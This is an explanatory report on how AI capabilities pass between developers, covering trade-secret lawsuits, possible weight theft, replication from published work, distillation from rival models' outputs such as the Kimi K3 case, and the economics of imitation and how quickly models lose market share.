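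xAI then asked for six months to investigate. Lin refused, because xAI should have looked into the facts before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The new complaint, filed in March, argued that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets by asking about past projects during the hiring process. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good and called such questions "routine", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reported.

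Both rulings came before discovery, when a plaintiff can demand the other side's internal records. Lin assumed xAI's factual claims were true and decided that OpenAI would still not be liable. The case therefore does not settle whether any of xAI's secrets reached OpenAI.

### xAI's lawsuit against Xuechen Li

xAI had sued Li separately in August 2025. Its complaint said that Li sold about $7m of company shares, quit three days later, and afterwards admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, to stealing secrets about Grok and trying to hide it, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI filed.

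In September a judge temporarily barred Li from any role at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that its files had been deleted, and OpenAI withdrew its job offer. Beck Reed Riden notes that xAI lost part of its case against OpenAI by winning this order. Li never started work there, so xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI had used the code through him. In the February ruling Lin wrote that xAI might have valid claims against "a couple of its former employees". The best-supported allegation in the dispute is thus that one engineer took files, which doesn't establish that a rival gained a capability from them.

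### The files taken from Google

The case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, reached a jury. Prosecutors said Ding uploaded more than 500 confidential files to a personal account between May 2022 and May 2023, and a later indictment put the total above 1,000, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The files described Google's custom AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as a supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding founded a Chinese company called Zhisuan. Bloomberg Law's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* reported that Ding told investors only 10 people in the world, including Ding, could rebuild Google's AI supercomputing technology.

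In January 2026 the jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The theft convictions stood, although he described the thefts as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

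On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is also appealing to have the espionage convictions reinstated.

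In October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on a start-up programme that had invested in it, and on three related Chinese companies. The department said that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant theft of trade secrets, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). China's commerce ministry replied that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. Ding had argued before the trial that he never managed to disclose any secrets, Courthouse News Service reported. The jury's verdict establishes, subject to appeal, that Ding took the files, but not whether Zhisuan built anything with them.

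### Stolen weights

None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights by a competitor. The secrets xAI listed included Grok's source code, training methods and data-centre designs, and Google's files concerned hardware and infrastructure. The American accusations against Chinese developers are about model outputs.

Stolen weights are more useful than stolen code because a thief needs only enough hardware to run them, while turning the code into a model would still take the data, the chips and months of training.

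The lack of a confirmed case among these is only weak evidence that weight theft doesn't happen. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the victim may never notice, and a company that does notice may prefer not to tell its customers and investors. A copier could also train the stolen model further until its answers no longer resembled the original's.

### Rebuilding a rival's invention from public information

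Developers can learn a lot from rivals without stealing their files or hiring their staff. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. Within seven months of its release, a small team of academics had built RoseTTAFold, which came fairly close to its accuracy. On a measure of how closely predicted shapes match the real ones, Epoch AI puts RoseTTAFold at about 80 per cent and AlphaFold 2 at about 90. It also estimates that the academics used roughly half as much training compute as DeepMind.

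DeepMind published its full description of AlphaFold 2 on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published their own paper, so they couldn't have worked from it. They knew the general outline, including that AlphaFold 2 used attention (a method by which a model weighs the relevance of each part of its input to the others), but not the exact architecture or how DeepMind had trained it. However, they were specialists in protein structure, and a team without that background would probably have achieved less with the same hints.

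OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first reasoning model. Several other developers had their own within months, including DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. If so, working out the idea took far less time than turning it into a product, since Anthropic didn't release a reasoning model until February 2025.

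This evidence is messier than the AlphaFold case. OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so the true lag is longer than the dates suggest. Rivals may already have been working on similar ideas, in which case they would soon have reached the same result anyway. OpenAI also accuses DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so R1 may not have come from public information alone.

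### Knowing that something works

Epoch AI compares this kind of catching up to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister ran the first one in May 1954, and John Landy ran another the following month. Once one developer has shown that something is possible, others put serious effort into it.

The effect is easy to see in the arithmetic. Let *p* be the chance that a project succeeds, *V* what it earns if it does, and *C* its cost. The expected profit is

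*pV* − *C*.

Suppose a project costs $100m and would earn $250m if it succeeded (the figures are invented). A developer that puts the chance of success at 30 per cent expects to lose $25m, so it doesn't start. Then a more optimistic rival tries the idea and launches a working product. The developer now puts its own chance at 80 per cent. Coming second would reduce its earnings to, say, $150m, but it now expects to make a profit of $20m.

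The leader can't easily keep this information to itself, because it has to show customers that the product works to sell it. But it can hide the method, which keeps the follower's costs up. The follower still has to train its own model, and Epoch AI points out that a three-month training run, for example, gives the leader another three months to move ahead. Leaders also learn from discoveries that smaller developers and universities make first, which is one reason they still read academic papers.

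### How the channels compare

The table compares these channels with distillation. The lags for stolen code and weights are estimates based on the work a thief would still have to do, because neither the xAI nor the Google case provides a measured lag.

| Channel | Cost to the copier | Lag | Legality in the United States | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival's outputs | API fees, then training | Weeks to months | Breaks the rival's terms if they forbid it | The provider can see the requests but not the training |
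| Hired staff | High salaries, then the cost of rebuilding | Months | Lawful unless the new employer induces theft or acquires or uses secrets | The move is often public, but the know-how is not |
| Stolen code and designs | Little to obtain, but much to put into use | Probably months | Illegal | Download records may expose the theft, but rarely the use |
| Stolen weights | Hardware to run the model | Possibly days | Illegal | Low if the thief keeps the model private |
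| Papers and product launches | Free to read, but expensive to rebuild | Months, and seven for RoseTTAFold | Lawful, though patents may restrict some uses | Open, though a follower need not admit the debt |

Stealing weights would save a copier the most, but it is also the channel with the least public evidence. The lawful channels leave the copier with most of the work, but a leader can't close them without giving up benefits. To stop know-how from leaving, it would have to stop its staff from changing jobs, and then it couldn't hire experienced people from rivals either.

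### Why court records miss most transfers through people

Court records miss most of what employees bring to a new company, because most of it is general skill and knowledge that they may lawfully use elsewhere. When someone does take files, the former employer sues only if it notices and decides that a public fight is worth it. Suppose 200 researchers change companies in a year and all bring something useful. If 10 also take files, and their old employers catch four and sue over one, the court records will contain one transfer out of 200.

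The employer must then prove what happened inside another company. In older industries, it could often do this with evidence visible from outside. Beck Reed Riden describes a 2019 case in which WeRide, a self-driving car company, accused a rival of using its source code. The rival had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The rival had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the car's roof. The judge thought this was enough for a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies until the trial.

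Speed is much weaker evidence in AI, where competent rivals can lawfully reproduce a new idea within months. A finished model also has no equivalent of the radar on the roof, because even its own developers usually can't trace an ability to a particular piece of code. An employer would need the rival's internal records, which it can demand only if its case reaches discovery. If a judge finds that the employer sued in bad faith, it may also have to pay the other side's legal fees. OpenAI raised this possibility against xAI, although such awards are rare.

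Court records can also make transfers look more common than they are. xAI named eight people in its lawsuit but accused only two of taking source code, and one of those two never worked for OpenAI. Public career histories would give a better count of moves between companies. To find out how much each move helped the new employer, an investigator would need to see how its research changed after the person arrived.

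## How much capability a copier gains

The dispute over distillation depends largely on how much it helps a competent developer that already has researchers, data and chips. Most experiments use small student models, and no developer has published a comparison of the same frontier model trained with and without a rival's outputs. Estimates for companies such as Moonshot therefore combine results from small experiments with indirect evidence from finished models.

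### A tenfold gap in compute

In April 2026 Epoch AI asked whether developers with little compute could keep up with those that have a lot. Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and OpenAI's advantage was even larger. Methods that help every developer equally don't close this gap, but distillation from a stronger model mostly helps the follower. Epoch AI therefore thinks distillation is the most plausible way for developers with less compute to keep up.

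Epoch AI thinks the evidence weakly suggests that a copier could reach a given level of ability with several times less compute. If this efficiency gain were threefold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would perform as if it had three-tenths. Epoch AI doubts that the gain reaches tenfold.

Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of how Ai2 made it, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper limit on the saving from distillation. OpenAI's "mini" models run fast enough to suggest that they have several times fewer weights than the models OpenAI distilled them from, yet human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56 per cent of the time. But OpenAI had full access to the larger models, which an outsider never has. The first saving is also in training data and the second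 in weights, and neither is easy to convert into compute.

Epoch AI adds that distilled models may do better on popular tests than in general use. The mini models, for instance, often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual recall. Leaders can also keep their strongest models private, and a copier still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

A saving in compute can be converted roughly into time. If *k* is the saving and *g* is the factor by which a leader's effective compute grows each year, counting both new chips and better methods, the saving is worth

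12 × log *k* / log *g* months.

If *g* is 10, a twofold saving is worth 3.6 months and a fivefold saving 8.4 months. The same saving is worth more months if leaders progress more slowly. The 3.6-month figure is close to Lambert's "few months on a specific domain", although Epoch AI was describing a broad range of abilities.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its students

The most detailed public results come from DeepSeek, which trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on answers from its own R1. It used 800,000 examples averaging about 5,000 tokens each, or roughly 4 billion tokens in all. Epoch AI compares the resulting models on three tests: AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for secondary-school students; MATH, a wider collection of competition problems; and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

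| Model | Weights used per token | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept 91 per cent of its teacher's AIME score, and the smallest kept 36 per cent. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses only some of them for each token, so it is bigger than the second column suggests. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad set of abilities.

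These scores show how close the students came to R1, but not how much they improved. To estimate that, Epoch AI asked how much pre-training compute an ordinary model would need to match the students. It appeared to need several times as much as they did on GPQA, and multiple orders of magnitude more on MATH. Epoch AI finds the size of this difference suspicious.

Some of the difference comes from the conversion into compute. If ordinary pre-training adds *s* points to a score for every tenfold increase in compute, a gain of *d* points is equivalent to multiplying compute by

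10^(*d*/*s*).

Suppose distillation adds 10 points on each of two tests. If a tenfold increase in compute normally adds 5 points on the first test, the gain there is equivalent to using 100 times the compute. If a tenfold increase normally adds 20 points on the second, the gain is equivalent to using only about three times the compute.

The tests also differ in how much specialist knowledge they require. A student may have seen most of the theorems it needs for MATH in pre-training, and R1's reasoning traces show it how to apply them. GPQA also requires specialist facts. A trace can teach only the facts it mentions, and GPQA could test thousands of others, which a small model has less room to store. GPQA scores therefore fall faster than MATH scores as the student gets smaller. Guessing among GPQA's four options gives 25 per cent, so the smallest student is less than 9 points above chance,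 while R1 is more than 46 points above it.

Epoch AI says in a footnote that the student models learned from R1's full probability distributions, which an API would not return. Hugging Face says DeepSeek instead used plain supervised fine-tuning on R1's text, which fits DeepSeek's description of the data as 800,000 written examples. The results are therefore more relevant to outside copiers than the footnote implies, if they can get full reasoning traces.

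A newer experiment found a similar split between mathematics and other subjects. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used text from GPT-5.2, bought through an API, to teach Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model. The best method raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 24 to 65 per cent, but the gain on three tests outside mathematics, including GPQA Diamond, was less than 2 points. Qwen3-4B has a mode that reasons at length before answering, and the study started from the mode that does not. Part of the 41-point gain may therefore come from bringing out an ability the model already had.

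### What changed after 2023

Researchers were more pessimistic about imitation before reasoning models appeared. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace, Snell and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion to 13 billion weights on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Human raters thought the models were competitive with ChatGPT, but automated tests showed that they had closed little or none of the gap on tasks the training data did not cover well. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, orderly style, which hid their factual errors from the raters. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from building better pre-trained models than from imitation.

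R1's student models were trained on about 27 times as much teacher-generated data as the largest set in the 2023 study, and they started from stronger pre-trained models. Their data consisted of reasoning traces instead of short ChatGPT answers. For mathematics and programming problems, a developer can often check the final answer and discard the traces that got it wrong. The tests were also different. AIME is graded on correct answers, so a student model can't score well just by imitating its teacher's style.

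The GPQA results suggest that the older finding still holds for facts. The 2023 advice to improve the pre-trained model also remains sound, since the larger Qwen students gained much more from the same 800,000 examples.

### Experiments with a comparison group

Several studies from 2026 compare a student model taught by a stronger model with a similar model trained without one. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small Meta model, on reasoning traces from three commercial models, and trained a comparison model only on questions and their answers. The table gives the scores, averaged over three runs, on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems.

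| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The traces raised the student's GSM8K score by about 50 points beyond what it gained from questions and answers alone, but added only 1 to 5 points on the harder MATH problems. The untrained model's score of below 1 per cent on primary-school arithmetic suggests that it often failed to answer in the form the test expected. Some of the gain may come from learning that form, which a copier could teach without a rival's help. The study also found that summaries of a teacher's reasoning helped, though less than full traces, so hiding the full trace only partly limits what a copier can learn.

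*DistillGuard* (2026) started with a more capable student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and taught it with a larger model from the same family. The student's score on a 500-problem version of MATH fell from 68.4 per cent to 67.8, a difference of three problems. Its programming score fell by 3 points and its conversation score rose slightly. The two models had similar pre-training, which may be why the student gained so little from the teacher.

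When the researchers removed the reasoning and trained the same student on final answers alone, its mathematics score dropped to 31.4 per cent. Final answers alone had helped the Llama model on MATH, but its score was very low to begin with. A developer can make a good model worse by carelessly training it on a rival's answers, which gives some support to Lambert's view that using them well is a research problem.

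Neither study tests what matters most to a frontier developer: whether a rival's outputs are better training data than what the developer could generate itself. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) tested this for financial reasoning in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*. They trained one version of an American open-weight model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash and another on the model's own answers, and both reached the same score. The test covered only one field, and their company, CTGT, markets AI to financial firms and was presenting its own model. But the result shows that if researchers compare a distilled model only with the same model before distillation, they can attribute gains to the teacher that the student could have made alone.

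### How much text the exchanges contain

A copier needs enough data as well as a good model to copy. In February, Anthropic attributed roughly 16.4 million exchanges to MiniMax and Moonshot. Lambert estimates in Interconnects that these exchanges contained roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens in total, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each.

That is 8 to 20 times the 20 billion tokens in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Lambert thinks such a set could reasonably be ten times larger, and that this much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. The estimate depends on the average length of these exchanges, which nobody has published.

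The count may also include the same text many times, because a programming agent resends the conversation so far with every new request. Suppose a task takes 20 requests and each adds 1,000 tokens of new text. The first exchange contains 1,000 tokens and the last contains 20,000, so the average is 10,500, within Lambert's range. But the whole task contains only 20,000 tokens of distinct text. If each of the 16.4 million exchanges added 1,000 new tokens, together they would contain 16.4 billion distinct tokens, a little less than Olmo 3's set.

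Lambert's assumption is harder to apply to the larger counts from September. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, 75 to 190 times as many as Olmo 3's set has. That would be an extraordinary amount of fine-tuning data, so it is more likely that many of the exchanges were short or repetitive, or that Alibaba wanted them for other work.

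DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, which Lambert dismissed as negligible, come to between 1.5 and 3.75 billion tokens on the same assumption, not far below the 4 billion that turned Qwen models into capable reasoners. A few billion well-chosen tokens can therefore greatly improve a model that has never learned to reason, but DeepSeek already had reasoning models.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The $5.6 million training cost that the US security agencies dispute comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3. DeepSeek multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. According to the report, the figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips.

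Treating the figure as the cost of creating V3 is therefore misleading. Mowshowitz recalls in *On Kimi K3* that many people did so, comparing the compute cost of one training run with the entire budgets of OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek still spent less on a like-for-like comparison, but by a much smaller margin.

The price of distilled data, which the agencies say the $5.6 million figure omits, can explain little of the difference. If DeepSeek had bought 4 billion tokens, as many as it later used to teach the Qwen models, at $15 per million, it would have paid $60,000, about 1 per cent of that figure. At four times the price, it would have paid $240,000. To spend another $5.6 million at $15 per million, it would have needed to buy about 373 billion tokens, close to the top of Lambert's estimate for MiniMax and Moonshot together.

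The agencies have a better argument if they mean what the data would have cost without a rival's model. Paying experts a hypothetical $50 for each of 800,000 worked solutions would have cost DeepSeek $40 million. Copying could therefore save a developer far more than it spends on the copied text. But the $40 million would be money DeepSeek avoided spending, so its accounts would have been right to omit it.

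The agencies have not shown how much of V3's training data came from American models. The larger known omission from V3's reported training cost is DeepSeek's own research. That supports the view that a copier still has to pay for a lot of its own work.

### Kimi K3's scores

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is the best recent case for testing these estimates, because the White House accused the company of copying Claude Fable 5 to build it. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that researchers saw no evidence for the claim and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations.

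Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, gave K3 a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index in July, compared with 60 for Fable 5. K3 scored 13 points higher than Moonshot's previous model, K2.6. A copier that learned a great deal from Claude could end up just behind it, but so could any strong developer that came third without copying.

The tests that Moonshot chose to publish are more favourable to K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 35 of them, with K3 ahead of Fable 5 on 12 and ahead of the older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. On SWE-Marathon, a test of long programming jobs, K3 scored 42 per cent and Fable 5 35 per cent. These results don't rule out copying, because a student model can outperform its teacher on some tests, as Inkling did, but they do suggest that K3 learned something from other sources. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi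 K3* (2026), the weaker Opus 4.8 answered requests that Fable 5 refused in some of the tests, which may have lowered Fable 5's scores.

The figures Moonshot published show no obvious weakness in K3's mathematics, though they do not include a text-only competition. On MathVision, which sets problems with diagrams, K3 scored 94.3 per cent, against 94.8 for Fable 5. The clearest gap was on Humanity's Last Exam, where K3 trailed Fable 5 by about 10 points without tools. That test draws on a wide range of expert knowledge, so the gap fits the pattern of distillation transferring reasoning more easily than facts. However, a model pre-trained with less compute would show the same weakness even if its developer had copied no one.

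### Whether Fable 5 came too early or too late

Fable 5 took first place on the index on 9 June, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and Moonshot released K3 only 37 days later. Lambert thinks Fable probably came too late to affect K3. Mowshowitz thinks distillation from Claude, likely largely from Fable, clearly contributed to K3's capability but doesn't come close to explaining all of it.

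Lambert's position fits better with how Moonshot built the model. *Kimi K3*, a set of research notes on the company's technical report, describes supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning for nine specialist versions, which Moonshot merged into one model. Fable's outputs would have been most useful during supervised fine-tuning, but using them there would have left little time for the later stages. Moonshot could have used older Claude models for months, which would also fit Anthropic's report that Moonshot's traffic went mostly to Opus.

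### The size of K3 and the trend line

Moonshot also made K3 much bigger than K2.6, with 2.8 trillion weights instead of 1 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has 753 billion. codepointer reports in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* that K3 uses 104 billion of its weights for each token. Moonshot says its new architecture and training methods make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability. Copying a rival's answers doesn't give a developer the chips needed to train such a large model, though rivals' papers may have contributed to the design.

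K3's size alone could explain much of its improvement over K2.6. Mowshowitz thinks its practical ability may be about what would be expected of a Kimi model with 2.8 trillion weights. But a larger model can also gain more from copying, as the larger Qwen students gained more from R1's examples than the smaller ones did.

A preliminary, unofficial result put K3 exactly on the trend line for Chinese models on Epoch AI's capability index, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. If Fable had given Moonshot a sudden boost, K3 should have scored above the line, unless something else had held it back. The result is little evidence about older copying, because the line may already include its effects. For example, if independent work raised Chinese models' scores by 10 points a year and copying added another 5, the line would rise by 15 points a year, and a third of that rise would come from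 copying even for a model exactly on the line.

Comparisons between developers also give little support for a simple link between copying and capability. DeepSeek's V4 Pro and Moonshot's K2.6 both scored 44 on the Artificial Analysis index, although Anthropic had attributed about 23 times as many exchanges to Moonshot as to DeepSeek in February. This comparison is weak evidence because the companies may have copied other American models or copied without being detected, and their own research and compute differ. Other tests show a larger lag for DeepSeek. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put V4 Pro about 8 months behind the American frontier in April.

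### Why K3 was weak at hacking

K3 did much worse on tests of hacking. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by British and American government institutes, tested K3 on 41 known weaknesses in the software that runs programs inside the Chrome browser. K3 never managed to run its own code on a target, while the leading American models did so in 20 cases on average. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached 28.5. K3 still beat GLM-5.2 on both tests.

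The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber exploits* argues that distillation could explain why K3 is weak at these exploits but strong in areas where Claude answers requests. Claude's public version blocks advanced hacking requests, so a company that copied its answers would collect few good examples of hacking. The institutes turned off the American models' safeguards for the test, so they measured abilities that a copier could hardly have reached.

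The argument is plausible, but it appears not to hold in biology. Mowshowitz reports that K3 did better than expected on GeneBench-Pro, a test of judgement in computational biology on which Fable refused most requests. Moonshot may have found suitable data elsewhere, or K3 may have applied general reasoning it had learned from Claude. Either explanation would weaken the inference from refusals to hacking scores.

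Moonshot could also have left hacking tasks out of its training data, or had too few practice environments for them. Long attacks are difficult for any model that trails the frontier, and Chinese models have lagged on the institutes' hacking tests since early 2025. The assessment was also preliminary and used only a few tests. Its results are therefore consistent with copying, but would be almost as likely if Moonshot had developed its model independently.

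### What would happen if the leaders slowed down

Gavin Leech, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that 15 per cent of K3's unusually large benchmark gains came from distilling Claude, including 7 percentage points from having leading models select the best of K3's attempts. He attributes another 25 per cent to tuning the model for benchmarks. Nobody has checked these guesses by retraining K3 without Claude's outputs.

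tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, propose a different comparison. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own compute, staff and data from what they get from the United States, including distilled outputs, smuggled chips and bought training environments. They call distillation's influence "plausibly significant" and ask what the gap would look like if American developers slowed down. A developer that depended heavily on fresh American outputs would close most of the gap and then slow down too, because it would run out of better answers to copy. One with enough research and compute of its own would keep improving and eventually overtake them.

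## How copying affects investment in new models

If copiers depend on leaders for fresh outputs, both groups have a stake in whether copying discourages leaders from building new models. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from IAPS, a think tank that wants governments to intervene, warns that distillation could "weaken the commercial incentives underpinning frontier AI investment". The worked example in the section on cheap copying showed how this could happen, but its figures were invented. Evidence from older industries, AI model sales and companies' spending is more mixed.

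### Imitation in older industries

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. On average, imitating a product cost about 65 per cent as much as developing it and took about 70 per cent as long. Rivals copied roughly 60 per cent of the successful patented products within four years.

Patents did little to slow imitators, raising the cost of imitation in electronics by only about 7 per cent. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed managers, who rated a head start and the experience of producing first well above patents as ways to keep the returns from research. Pharmaceuticals were the main exception. Most companies therefore invested in products that rivals could copy, as long as copying took time and money.

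That lesson applies to AI better than the averages do. At 65 per cent of the leader's cost, copying the model in the worked example would cost $650m, well above the $480m at which copying stops being profitable. But distillation may cost a smaller share, because a distiller can put a rival's answers straight into its training data, while a company imitating a machine had to work out how to manufacture it. On the other hand, a machine may still sell years after its first release, whereas a copier that took 70 per cent as long as the leader to build an AI model might find that customers had already switched to newer models.

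### When competition increases investment

Competition also changes how much a company gains by moving ahead. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and four co-authors compared British companies' patents with their profit margins and found an inverted U, with innovation rising as competition increased from a low level, then falling as it became intense.

Their explanation is that the effect of competition on investment depends on how far apart the companies are. In an invented example, a company with a clear lead earns $200m a month and a company that has fallen behind earns nothing. Two companies that are level earn $100m each if competition between them is mild, or $60m each if it is fierce. Fierce competition raises the gain from pulling ahead of a level rival from $100m to $140m, so level companies invest more. But it cuts the gain from catching up from $100m to $60m,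 so a company that is behind invests less. Where competition is mild, rivals tend to stay level, so more competition leads them to invest more. Where it is already fierce, one company is usually ahead, and more competition mainly discourages the others from trying to catch up.

Aghion had earlier modelled imitation directly with Christopher Harris, Peter Howitt and John Vickers in *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (2001). In their model, a little imitation almost always speeds up growth, because it lets rivals catch up and gives them a reason to innovate to get ahead. Too much imitation slows growth, because a lead ends too soon to justify the investment. Distillation could therefore raise leaders' investment if it brings followers close, but lower it if followers can catch up almost immediately. The model gives no threshold for AI, so the effect depends on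 how long a lead lasts and how much it earns.

### How quickly a model loses its market

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) measures how quickly models lose their market to rivals. A trained model doesn't wear out, so it loses value only when customers find something better.

The researchers tracked model versions, each a fixed set of weights sold under its own name and price. Their sales data covered February 2024 to October 2026 and came from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software companies can easily switch between developers' models. They multiplied the tokens each version processed by its posted price to get its revenue, then divided that by the revenue of all paid versions to get its revenue share. They defined depreciation as the rate at which that share falls. They called a version "frontier" if, when it was released, it ranked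 in the top tenth of versions on sale by capability.

The median frontier version lost half its revenue share in the 12 weeks after its fourth week on sale, three quarters in 20 weeks and about 96 per cent in a year. Newer versions from other companies took roughly four fifths of the lost share. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how the researchers modelled customers' loyalty to a developer. Price changes accounted for almost none of the loss.

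A model version can lose market share without losing much income if total spending grows. Spending on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold during a typical frontier version's first year, so the median version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8 per cent less than at the start. The largest developers' total revenue grew more slowly. If spending on OpenRouter had grown at their rate, the version's income would have fallen by 67 to 78 per cent.

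The researchers' demand model predicts that a version's share falls at a yearly rate of

*θ*(1 − *s*)*g*,

where *θ* measures how strongly customers respond to capability, *s* is the version's own share of the market and *g* is the yearly growth in rivals' capability. Their estimates of 2.74, 0.016 and 1.03 give a rate of 2.78. The rate they measured separately, without using *θ* or *g*, was 2.56, which would leave a version with *e*^−2.56, or about 8 per cent, of its original share after a year.

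How quickly a frontier version loses share depends on the type of work. Its share halves in nine weeks in programming and in seven months in role-play, but in translation it doesn't fall at all during the first year. Programming, where share falls fastest, is also the skill that copiers of Claude allegedly wanted most.

Zhang and colleagues do not separate rivals that copied from rivals that worked independently, so their results can't show how much faster copying makes a model lose its market. The results do suggest how much revenue a developer could lose if rivals caught up sooner. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match a proprietary model's score. If a version's revenue halved every 12 weeks in a market that was not growing, its developer would collect about 54 per cent of the version's lifetime revenue in that time. If copying halved the time, the developer would collect only about 32 per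 cent before the rival caught up.

Developers keep investing in short-lived models partly because work on each one helps them build the next. The data, methods and infrastructure that a developer carries forward lose about 39 to 50 per cent of their value a year, far less than a single version does. A rival that distils a model copies some of that version's behaviour but gains little of the know-how behind it.

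### What the ratio of 0.74 means

A developer deciding whether to build a better model counts the extra profit it expects to make. It has no financial reason to count the profit its rivals lose when it takes their customers, which economists call business stealing, or the value its own customers get beyond what they pay. Developers therefore have an incentive to invest too much from society's point of view if the rivals' loss is larger than the customers' gain, and too little if it is smaller.

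Zhang and colleagues estimate that the profit taken from rivals is 0.74 times the value that customers get without paying for it. Suppose, using figures chosen to match the paper's estimates, that an improvement raises the developer's profit by $100m before development costs, gives customers $66m of unpaid value, and reduces rivals' profit by $49m. The total gain is $117m. If the improvement costs $110m to develop, society gains $7m overall, but the developer loses $10m.

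The ratio depends only on market shares if developers set prices as the model assumes:

(1 − *s*₀ − *s*) / (1 − *s*).

Here *s* is the share of each leading developer and *s*₀ is the share of the "outside option", which in the theory is an open-weight model that hosts sell at cost. The estimate assumes for simplicity that the three leading developers had equal shares, which were 27 per cent each in the last quarter used. The outside option had the other 19 per cent. A developer that improves its model draws customers from each alternative in proportion to that alternative's share. Its two rivals hold 54 of the 73 percentage points of the market it does not serve, so they lose a fraction 54 ÷ 73, or 0.74, of the customers it gains. The rest come from the outside option, and nobody loses profit on them because hosts sell that model at cost.

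The data match this definition only loosely. The measured outside option consists of free services, models the researchers couldn't identify and many small models, while the larger paid open-weight models count as ordinary competitors. The ratio also varies from 0.15 to 0.89 across the main estimates of customers' price sensitivity and assumed profit margins of 40 to 80 per cent. It stays below 1, so the conclusion that developers invest too little still holds.

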